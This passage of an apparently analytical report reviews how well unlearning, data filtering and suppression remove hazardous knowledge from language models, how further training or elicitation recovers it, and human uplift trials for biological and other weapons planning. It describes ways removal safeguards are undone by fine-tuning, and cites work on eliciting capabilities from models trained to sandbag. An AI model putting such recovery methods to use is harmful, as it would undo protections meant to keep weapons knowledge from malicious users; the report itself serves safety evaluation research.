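| Gradient ascent | 29.3 | 24.1 | 7.4 | 84.0 |
| PALU | 80.4 | 67.4 | 79.8 | −0.9 |

PALU, which alters only selected tokens in an answer, looks far better in the first three columns but had no effect in the last. The kind of reasoning that was hardest to block varied by method, so a tester can't rely on a single difficult format.

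Whether a fact survives unlearning also depends on how well connected it is, though again not consistently. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored questions about Harry Potter and US senators by how closely the people and things mentioned are tied to the rest of the subject. Before unlearning, models were more likely to recall well-connected facts, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After a method that trains the model to give generic answers, the correlations were still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers, they were negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, so well-connected facts were somewhat less likely to survive than poorly connected ones. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation, so connectedness is a poor predictor of whether any one fact will survive.

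*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) reports that models forget rare facts more efficiently than common ones on probability-based measures.

### Removing the neighbours as well

If a model can recover a removed fact from facts linked to it, a developer can remove some of the linked facts too. In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) link training examples that share people, relations or wording, and apply weaker unlearning to the neighbours of the examples chosen for removal. On invented author profiles, 47 per cent of test prompts still brought back a removed answer, 46 percentage points fewer than when only the chosen examples were unlearned. The largest reduction on any dataset was 49.5 points.

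Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, choose the neighbours more selectively. They search a model for paths that support the target, then calculate a minimum cut, which is the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path they found. If ten paths all pass through one fact, for example, removing that fact breaks all ten. They tested this on Harry Potter facts with models of 27 and 31 billion parameters. The following results are for the larger one, Google's Gemma 4, with NPO and training on a retain set:

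| Facts removed | Score for breaking paths | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% |

The cut saved most of the neighbourhood but left much of the support in place. It can break only the paths that the search found, and the training does not fully erase every targeted fact. The method also did worse with more targets. With the other model, Qwen3.5, the average score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

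The score in this study follows the logic of a bottleneck more closely than the other measures do. Wang and colleagues set the confidence of a path equal to that of its weakest fact, because an inference fails if any fact it needs is missing. They average over all the paths to a target, so a method can score 0.9 while leaving one path in ten open. Their formal definition of deep unlearning is stricter because it requires every path to be weak.

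### What this means for bottlenecks

Even if a developer knew which facts decide success and confirmed that a model could no longer state them, a user might still be able to work them out. A test that only asks for the deciding facts directly can't detect this, and that includes the harmless-subject experiments that could compare those facts with the average.

It is much less clear how serious this weakness would be for hazardous knowledge. All of these studies try to remove chosen facts from a model that keeps the rest of the subject, where leakage should be greatest. Filtering or gradient routing aimed at a whole subject should also remove many of the supporting facts, though those shared with a neighbouring subject would remain. None of the studies tests either technique. Some also choose targets that are unusually easy to infer. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose the 100 known facts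 with the most supporting paths. A bottleneck is by definition hard to find elsewhere, so it may have fewer links than a fact about a famous fictional character and may be easier to remove permanently, but nobody has checked this.

The facts are also ordinary ones about families, buildings, films and prizes, which fit neatly into triples. A triple could hold "the left pedal unscrews clockwise", but not the feel for spoke tension needed to straighten a wheel or the judgement to notice that a repair is going wrong. Qian and colleagues state that their benchmark covers only explicit factual knowledge, and in practice the others do too, so a model could pass all of them and still be a good troubleshooter.

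The main scores also give every target the same weight, whether it is trivial or decisive. A brief search found no published studies that weight removed facts by their importance to a task. Two studies use other weights, neither of which depends on what a user is trying to do. Wang and colleagues weight a supporting fact by the model's confidence in it, so that the cut spares what the model knows best, and Khan and colleagues weight a training example by how strongly it seems to support recovery of the target.

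## How much removed knowledge can be recovered

The tests described so far score a model as its developer left it, but someone who trains the model further or puts more work into questioning it may get more knowledge out of it. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then alter the model. Measuring how easily the knowledge can be recovered is also useful for models that stay on a company's servers, because it helps show whether a high loss means the knowledge is gone or only that the model has stopped expressing it.

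### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can do. Too little elicitation can understate a model's ability, for example because the tester wrote poor prompts or gave the model no tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation describes only one way of testing the model. It cites METR's finding that, on certain AI agent tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version.

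How much effort testers should make depends on which attackers they are meant to represent. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, commits the developer to testing with the resources that relevant attackers would have. The reviewers gave the developer 75 per cent on this point, partly because it had not said what it assumed those resources were.

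Researchers disagree somewhat about what a thorough test establishes. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) treats tests that only prompt a model as a lower bound on its ability, and cites an argument that tests which alter the model give something closer to an upper bound. O'Brien and colleagues also altered their models, but they call their results a lower bound on the worst case. Both descriptions can be right. Further training can teach a model new things, so the result may overstate what the model knew beforehand, but it may also understate what a better attempt would achieve.

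The work on reference-grafting used models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide an ability. An earlier study had concluded that one family of techniques could not bring out such abilities, but the new paper found a version of those techniques that worked as well as further training. A failed attempt to recover knowledge therefore does not rule out that a better attempt would succeed.

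### Counting the text needed

Someone who has forgotten how to repair bicycles may fail the same quiz as someone who never learned, but will need less time with the manual to catch up. The usual recovery test looks for the same difference in models. Researchers train the altered model on text from the removed subject and count the tokens needed to bring its loss on fresh text from that subject down to the level of an unaltered model. A small count suggests that the removal only hid the knowledge, while a large one suggests that the model has to learn the subject again.

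Shilov and colleagues ran this test on their Wikipedia models. After unlearning with Li and colleagues' method, the loss on biology returned to the ordinary level within 13 million tokens. Recovery took 85 million tokens after the weak filter and 92 million after either the strict filter or selective gradient masking. The full training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so recovery took about two thirds of that amount after gradient masking and less than a tenth after unlearning.

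A model that is worse at everything might also recover slowly. Shilov and colleagues checked this by comparing the gradient-masked model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance. In the later stages, the gradient-masked model recovered much like the weakly filtered one. Its small lead over the weak filter may therefore come from being a slightly worse model overall, but that can't explain its large lead over unlearning, since the filtered models had the same lead.

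In the medical experiments by Rathi and Radford, the gap between filtering and unlearning was about tenfold.

### When the ranking changes

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to slow recovery more than filtering alone does. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then periodically used some of those documents during training to raise the model's medical loss. They compared this "suppression" with document filtering, token filtering, and unlearning applied after training to a model trained on filtered data. The table shows results for their largest models, which have about 1 billion parameters. The middle column shows the increase in average loss on correct answers to medical questions, compared with an ordinary model.

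| Method | Rise in loss on medical answers, before recovery | Medical text needed to recover (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 |

Unlearning made a typical token of a correct answer about 109 times less probable, compared with about 60 times for suppression, so a developer who looked only at the middle column would choose unlearning. But the unlearned model recovered with about a fourteenth as much text as the suppressed model. It also recovered faster than the token-filtered model, which had looked clearly weaker at first. Unlearning and suppression ranked differently on the two measures only at the two larger model sizes that Glarou and Jaggi tested. At the two smaller sizes, suppression was ahead on both.

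Another comparison used two small models trained with suppression that differed only in a technical detail of the training. Their losses on medical papers were 0.47 and 10.99 above the ordinary model's, yet they needed almost the same amount of text to recover, 1.66 and 1.62 times as much as document filtering required. Nearly all the extra loss in the second model disappeared almost as soon as the further training began.

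The advantage of suppression over document filtering grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest. That trend comes from one trained model per size, with a gentler form of suppression in the largest. The text needed to undo suppression also grew more slowly than the models' original training data, falling from about 0.017 per cent of that data to 0.010 per cent. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the amounts are small in absolute terms, and the models returned to the ordinary loss with every method they tested. The 0.10 million tokens that undid document filtering are roughly the length of one novel.

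### Recovery with a fixed amount of text

Roland and colleagues hold the amount of text constant instead of the target. They give every model the same small sample from each removed subject (about half a million tokens in the experiments on virology and the other specialised subjects), then recalculate the compute ratio. They call the result elicited forget performance. A lower score means the model recovered less of the subject.

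On the children's stories, the scores were as follows:

| Method | Compute ratio on removed topics | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix (separate modules, no shared core) | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Elicitation almost completely undid unlearning, while GRAM and filtering kept a good part of their effect. DEMix had learned very little about anything, and its compute ratio was only 0.18 even on the topics it was supposed to keep. Its elicited score makes it seem the best by far, so an elicited score is only meaningful alongside a score for retained knowledge.

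Roland and colleagues report that, on the specialised subjects, unlearning had a low ratio at first and a high one after further training. Glarou and Jaggi found the same kind of reversal.

The fixed sample also affects the trend with model size, because its half a million tokens were a smaller share of the training data for larger models. Roland and colleagues expected the elicited score to approach the original one partly for this reason. They say the sample represents a limited adversary, and they expect that even filtered models would partly recover with much more text or computing power.

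### Why the counts do not compare

O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest of these tests. Their filtered models still resisted recovery after further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the existing post-training methods they compared could withstand. The test ended there, so it doesn't show how much training would bring the knowledge back.

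| | Shilov and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 254 million | 1 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Subject removed | Biology on Wikipedia | Medicine | Proxies for hazardous biology |
| Result for document filtering | Recovered after 85 to 92 million tokens | Recovered after 0.10 million tokens | Still resistant at about 300 million |
| Main score | Average loss | Average loss | Accuracy on questions |

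By these figures, the effect of document filtering lasted at least 850 times as long in the Wikipedia experiment as in the medical one. Much of that difference probably reflects how hard it was to match the ordinary model, rather than how well the filter worked. The ordinary Wikipedia model was trained on a lot of biology written in the same style as the test articles, so its loss on them was hard to match. In the medical experiment, the models were trained on educational web pages but tested on medical papers. The filtered 1-billion-parameter model's loss on those papers started only 0.21 above the ordinary model's, and it could close some of that gap by learning how medical papers are written.

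The two studies reached opposite results on whether unlearning is easier to undo than filtering. Undoing unlearning took about a seventh as much text as undoing filtering in the Wikipedia experiment, but one and a half times as much in the medical one. The results differ because Glarou and Jaggi applied unlearning on top of filtering, so their figure for unlearning includes whatever protection the filter gave.

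Token counts also depend on how hard the testers try. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the conditions under which each model recovered fastest, and a less thorough search would have given larger counts, making removal look more effective. Switching to another standard training algorithm roughly doubled the count for document filtering in their smallest model, from 0.13 million to 0.27 million tokens. Some studies also count the same text again each time the model is trained on it. Comparisons are safest within one experiment, between removal methods tested with the same text, target and effort.

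A token count is also a poor measure of how difficult recovery would be for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not very many, since anyone able to train a model a little could train it for longer at little extra cost. They think collecting good text might be harder, but note that nobody understands well how the effort of collecting it relates to its effect on a model.

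### What comes back with the average

In most of these tests, a model counts as recovered when its average loss matches that of an ordinary model. But the average can hide missing knowledge after recovery, just as it can before. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, 10 of which carry the deciding facts. After further training on a lot of similar text, a model might predict the other 990 slightly better than an ordinary model does, with a loss 0.05 lower on each. Its average would then match the ordinary model's even if its loss on each deciding token were still 4.95 higher, meaning it gave each of those tokens about 1/140 of the probability that the ordinary model did. Conversely, if the first pages of the further training stated the deciding facts, the model might relearn them long before its average loss recovered.

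Glarou and Jaggi measured something close to the first case. They checked the loss on medical answers at the moment when each model's loss on medical papers had returned to the ordinary level. These figures are for models of 521 million parameters:

| Method | Rise in loss on medical answers, before | When the loss on medical papers had returned |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
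| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 5.33 | 2.32 |

None of the models had recovered its ability to predict the right answers. The model with document filtering had become slightly worse at this, although it had fully recovered by the usual measure. Part of the remaining gap is general damage, since at that point the four models were also 0.15 to 0.71 worse than the ordinary model on non-medical questions. But the gap on medical answers was much larger, so the usual measure can indicate recovery too early.

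The unlearned model is the exception to this slow recovery. It regained most of the knowledge it had seemed to lack and ended up close to the model with document filtering alone, as one would expect if unlearning had only hidden the knowledge that the filter let through. The suppressed and token-filtered models finished almost level, although suppression needed about nine times as much text to reach that point. When Glarou and Jaggi trained their two largest sizes of model for much longer, the suppressed models remained worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones but again finished level with the token-filtered ones.

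Whether a particular fact returns also depends on whether the new text contains it. A model that never learned a fact has to read it, or read enough to work it out, but an unlearned model may recover it without doing either. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after training on harmless text that does not include it. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on general text unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This is better evidence that filtering keeps knowledge out than any token count, because the models could not have learned the facts from that text.

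O'Brien and colleagues scored their models during recovery mainly on answers to questions, and Glarou and Jaggi tracked the loss on answers alongside the average loss. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) tracks "extraction strength", which is high when a model needs only the first few words of a removed answer to reproduce the rest. Shilov and colleagues used only loss, as did Roland and colleagues. Extraction strength comes closest to showing whether a model has recovered a particular answer, and a tester could calculate it separately for each fact that matters.

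O'Brien and colleagues suspect that test-taking shortcuts can also make a model's score recover when its knowledge has not. When the researchers interfered directly with the filtered models' activations, the models did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when the answer options were hidden.

### The open-book test

A model can also be useful without recovering any removed knowledge, if the user supplies the missing information. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. An expert should know the answer to each question without help, while someone without training should find it hard alone but trivial with the abstract. The models answered the questions without the abstract ("closed book") and with it ("open book").

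The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book version. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. No combination of defences worked when a model was both trained further and given the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that this weakness may matter less than it seems. If a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model probably adds little. They also see a benefit for companies that keep their models on their own servers, since these companies could filter a model and then give only trusted users access to a database of the sensitive material.

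The reply is convincing for a single fact that is easy to find and understand, but such a fact was never a bottleneck. It is less convincing when the user doesn't know what to search for, or has to combine many papers that are each hard to follow. The open-book test doesn't show how much a model would help in those cases, because each question came with the one abstract that made it trivial, and a person could have read the answer there too.

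The same reasoning applies to recovering knowledge by further training. Anyone who has collected text containing the deciding fact already has the fact, even if they have not yet found or understood it. Retraining a model on that text would mainly make the material easier to search, understand and apply.

Which score matters therefore depends on where the user can get the information. If a deciding fact is hard to find elsewhere, the relevant test is whether the model can state it closed book, including after serious attempts to elicit it. If the fact is public but hard to use, the model could score at chance on a closed-book test and still provide most of the help the user needs. A developer who reports only the closed-book score, or only the text needed to restore an average loss, leaves the model's help with using public facts unmeasured.

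## Trials in which people write answers and plans

Nearly all the scores so far come from models working alone. Uplift is how much a model helps people, so some researchers test people instead. One group uses an AI model and the internet, another uses only the internet, and the researchers estimate uplift from the difference in the quality of the groups' written work.

In some of these trials, participants answer questions that have known answers. Their responses are easy to mark, but each question usually counts equally, as in the benchmarks the questions come from. In other trials, participants write a plan for a whole project. An expert can check the plan for a single mistake that would ruin the project, but the mark is then the expert's opinion of a plan that nobody carries out.

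### Early trials

The first controlled trials found little uplift. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without language models from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues, who reviewed these trials before running their own, report that the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64 per cent of the time.

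OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. That year, Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 among 30 experts. These results are now mainly of historical interest because current models are far more capable. Even at the time, a trial with 15 teams could easily have missed a moderate effect.

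### Novices answering biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks. They spent up to 13 hours on the longest set.

Ten of the novices, with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science, took the six sets of questions, which included the Virology Capabilities Test. They alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long design or coding task, either with models or without. When using models, participants could consult several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

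Access to models raised the novices' adjusted accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper's headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

- internet only: 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053
- with models: 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18 per cent

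Accuracy itself therefore rose about three and a half times, but even with models, the novices got more than four out of five answers wrong by this adjusted measure.

Novices did better with models than without them on seven of the eight sets. With models, they also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5 per cent without models and 28 per cent with them, while experts averaged 22 per cent. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. If the novices with models took longer, the extra time would explain part of their lead over the experts, but not their lead over the novices without models.

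The only set without a gain was a long virology design task. The researchers gave every participant the published paper it was based on, and novices scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants who had the paper only needed to read it, not search the literature. If they are right, models help with a task like this mainly by finding the right source, and a user who already has it gains little. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out of the participants' version, and the models refused some requests.

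### Why novices did worse than the models they used

On most of the sets, the best model working alone beat the novices who had several models to consult.

| Percentage score | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 49.2 |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2 | 60.5 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 41.1 (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) |

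Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, is the clear exception. Zhang and colleagues think going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on such questions. But the novices could also search the internet, while the models answered from a single prompt. A few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped using that set early.

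Elsewhere, novices probably struggled to know which answers to trust. The researchers analysed what participants wrote and found that 83 per cent tried to check the models' output and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking an answer takes some knowledge of the subject, so novices may sometimes have rejected right answers because they could not recognise them.

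Participants also overestimated how well they had done. When they said they were completely confident, their scores averaged about 45 per cent with models and 35 per cent without. In a longer project, this overconfidence matters as much as the score, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to try again.

A trial with ordinary users therefore measures both the knowledge a model contains and how much of it those users can draw out. Uplift could grow without any new model, as people get better at using the existing ones. A developer who wants to know the most help a model could give has to test it with novices, with skilled users and on its own. Even skilled users may not get all the help a model could give. Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 describes getting the maximum scientific help from a model as error-prone even for expert researchers with long experience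 of language models.

Poor elicitation could also distort a test of knowledge removal. If users drew out only half of what a model knew about a subject, a developer could remove the other half without changing the users' scores, even though a more skilled user would notice the loss.

According to the paper's abstract, 89.6 per cent of participants with models reported little difficulty getting information despite the safeguards. The main text says that they gave no indication of difficulty, so the figure may include people who didn't comment on it either way.

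### Separate criteria for whole plans

In the largest trial of written plans, published in July 2026, 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in fictional scenarios. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran it on one of Amazon's own models before its release. They divided the participants for each type of weapon into three groups:

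- people who planned for a day with only the internet
- people who planned for a day with the model
- people who planned for a day with only the internet, then returned for four hours to revise their plans with the model

They call the advantage of starting with the model "generative uplift", and the improvement in the returning group's plans "revisionist uplift". No group revised its plans without the model, so the revisionist figure also includes the benefit of four extra hours and a chance to revise.

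Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. Each plan received four to six evaluations. The experts scored every stage as if the earlier stages had succeeded, then separately estimated the chance that the whole plan would work. The stage scores are therefore conditional on earlier success, as the product formula requires.

Gupta and colleagues set several criteria in advance and counted the model as providing uplift only if it met all of them, rather than combining the results into one score.

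| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Expert-level instruction (bar: 10%) | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Some technical instruction (bar: 70%) | 97.8% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Estimated success above historical rates | On one of two measures | No | Yes | No |

**Material uplift** requires a statistically significant rise of at least 10 per cent of the scale on at least one measure, in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. One measure at one stage is enough, so averaging over the other stages cannot hide a large gain there.

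The rule still treats equal percentage-point rises as equally important. If the estimated chance of passing a stage rose from 5 to 14 per cent, the chance of completing the whole plan would almost triple, but the rise would fall short of the required 10 points. A rise from 80 to 90 per cent would qualify, although it would increase the overall chance by only an eighth.

**Expert-level instruction** means the experts rated the model's teaching as comparable to that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The model easily met this criterion for all four weapon types, but material uplift appeared in only one, a difference that a single average over the criteria would have hidden. Good explanations evidently did not always lead to better plans, perhaps because participants could find the same material online or could not apply what they read.

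**Technical instruction** is a much cruder test. A conversation counts if a single response contains both a keyword from a list of instructional terms and a keyword from a list of scientific terms. The results are between 96 and 98 per cent for every weapon type, so the test hardly distinguishes between them.

The historical rates come from databases of past plots. For radiological weapons, 3 of 42 known plots led to actual use, so the threshold was set at 7 per cent, while the threshold for chemical weapons was 55 per cent. A type of attack that has usually failed therefore gets a low threshold, and the model can cross it with plans that would fall far short in another category. The method also compares experts' opinions of written plans with the outcomes of real attempts.

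Only the radiological results met every criterion. The other three do not rule out that the model helped, because each group had only 35 to 49 participants and the correction for multiple comparisons made moderate gains harder to detect. In at least one domain, the generative and revisionist results pointed in opposite directions.

Amazon then trained the model further against the kinds of help it had identified and updated its content moderation. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer crossed the thresholds when they tested it again. Criteria set in advance and blind marking leave a developer less room to interpret its own trial favourably, but Amazon still chose the thresholds and decided how to respond to the results.

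None of the trials in this section compared an ordinary model with one that had lost hazardous knowledge. But the retest is a useful template for judging knowledge removal, because it tests whether people still write better plans with the altered model.

### Average marks and critical failures

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of seven AI companies, lists a human uplift trial for only one of them, Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial was from the year before. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans using a detailed scoring guide.

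Gupta and colleagues report that the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The internet group averaged 25 per cent, so the Opus 4 group must have averaged about 63 per cent.

A plan with an average mark of 63 per cent could be a little vague throughout, or excellent except for a mistake that makes it useless. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that novices in an earlier trial did somewhat better with Claude, but that even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would make it fail in the real world.

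For its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counted such mistakes separately. It gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the published literature. Graders used a 96-point scoring guide with 18 "critical-failure gates", each marking an error that would make the whole procedure fail.

The 12 biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In another trial, ten biologists using the still older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6. They did better than the Opus 4.6 group, which suggests that small groups and different conditions can easily produce a difference of one failure. For example, the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

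A modest drop in the average could still make a large difference to the chance of a protocol with no critical failures. The following figures assume, for illustration, that all 18 gates are equally difficult and independent:

| | Mean critical failures | Gates passed | Chance of passing all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 63% | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 69% | 0.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 76% | 0.7% |
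| Anthropic's level for concern | 1.8 | 90% | 15% |

Under these assumptions, the fall in the mean number of critical failures from 6.6 to 4.3 makes a protocol with none about 27 times as likely, though still very unlikely. The real gates almost certainly differ in difficulty. If every biologist failed the same two gates, nobody would succeed, even if the mean fell to two.

The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6. The newer model seems to have improved the typical protocol but not the best one. The counts don't show whether both people failed at the same two gates, which would be very useful to know.

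Anthropic also had the model write five protocols on its own, with extra software tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than those by biologists working with the model. Like Zhang's novices, the biologists did not clearly improve on the model's own work, even though they had PhDs.

### An average over people

Counting critical failures keeps good marks elsewhere from hiding a fatal error. But Anthropic's threshold for concern was a mean of fewer than 1.8 failures across the group using the model, which brings back the averaging problem. If 11 of the 12 biologists had made five critical failures each and the twelfth had made none, the mean would have been 4.6, higher than the actual result, even though one person would have had a protocol with no known fatal error.

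Anthropic used a stricter rule in a second trial for the same report. Ten biologists had up to 16 hours each to write their own plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, and one plan that was credible and substantially improved by the model would have been enough for concern. The graders found no such plan, but they noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it.

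On benchmark questions, novices who deferred to the models did better because the models knew more than they did. But in a long plan, a user who accepts everything may also accept the one error that ruins it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that testers who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

### Feeling helped and having a working plan

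For its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave the scenario task to five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operational expert and someone skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but all five plans had critical gaps.

These results are compatible, because uplift is a comparison and a plan can improve a lot without becoming workable. Anthropic judged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of this model, could give a malicious actor significant uplift. The flawed plans don't contradict that judgement, but they do show why a "high uplift" rating is a poor substitute for checking whether the plan would work.

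Anthropic's June report also covers a harmless exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Three of the teams included a plant-disease specialist, and two of the other three outscored all of them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

But every team had the model, so the exercise cannot show how large that advantage would have been without it. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five by chance. In a repeat with five teams for the September report, the specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists'. The specialists' remaining advantage was in spotting small technical problems, including one that the model had not flagged.

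### Dependence on the judges

Anthropic does not publish its 18 gates. Readers therefore have to trust the list, and the count depends on it in several ways.

- **How the judges divide the work.** If they split one gate into three, a single misunderstanding could count as three failures.
- **Whether each error is really fatal.** A protocol may fail a gate and still work if there is another way to do that step, or if a competent biologist would notice the mistake and correct it.
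- **What the list leaves out.** A protocol can pass every gate and fail for a reason that the judges did not consider.

Judges can at least check a protocol against a published procedure, but for a new kind of plan they have to rely on overall impressions, which can differ widely. For example, three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

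*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It objects that the conclusion depends heavily on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings. Independent assessors with access to the private material could examine the reasoning without publishing it. They could also report whether the critical-failure counts reflect different people repeatedly failing the same gates, without naming the gates.

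### What a written plan cannot show

According to Gupta and colleagues, their study's most fundamental limitation is that nobody carried out the plans. The experts' estimates of success are forecasts that no one can test directly.

Time limits can make written plans look worse than a real attacker's, because an attacker might have weeks or months. Gupta and colleagues therefore told their judges not to penalise brief notes if the writer could probably have added the detail. This meant the judges had to guess what a participant knew but had not written down. Participants also could not see an attempt fail and ask the model why, though a model may be most useful at that point.

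Scores on written plans can also overstate how well people would carry them out, because writing a plan does not test hands-on skill. Anthropic warns that a significant gap would remain between writing even a perfect-scoring protocol and carrying it out, because the procedure is hard for experts too. Measuring how much a model helps with that gap requires a laboratory trial, such as the one conducted with 153 novices.

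## Laboratory trials and the dispute over hands-on skill

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran that trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself.

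In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, without the safety filters that normally block some answers.

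Participants got safety training and four hours of practice using language models, but nobody taught them laboratory technique. For each task they received a goal but no procedure, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who tested their samples did not know which group had produced them.

### Results at the end of eight weeks

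Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome, because a person who failed any one of them could not make the virus. The table identifies the core tasks by letter.

| | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% |
| Core task A | 69% | 55% |
| Core task B | 16% | 18% |
| Core task C | 18% | 12% |
| Extension task | 10% | 7% |
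| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Task A came closest (p = 0.059), and those in the model group who passed it needed fewer attempts than their counterparts in the internet group. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of the model group and 63 per cent of the internet group passed task A, a statistically significant difference. The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so this is only moderate evidence that models helped with task A.

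The main result is very imprecise because few people finished. The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut completion to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half. Five people finished in the internet group, so about 13 would have needed to finish in the model group for the gain to be statistically significant.

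The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would finish. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent for the two groups. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

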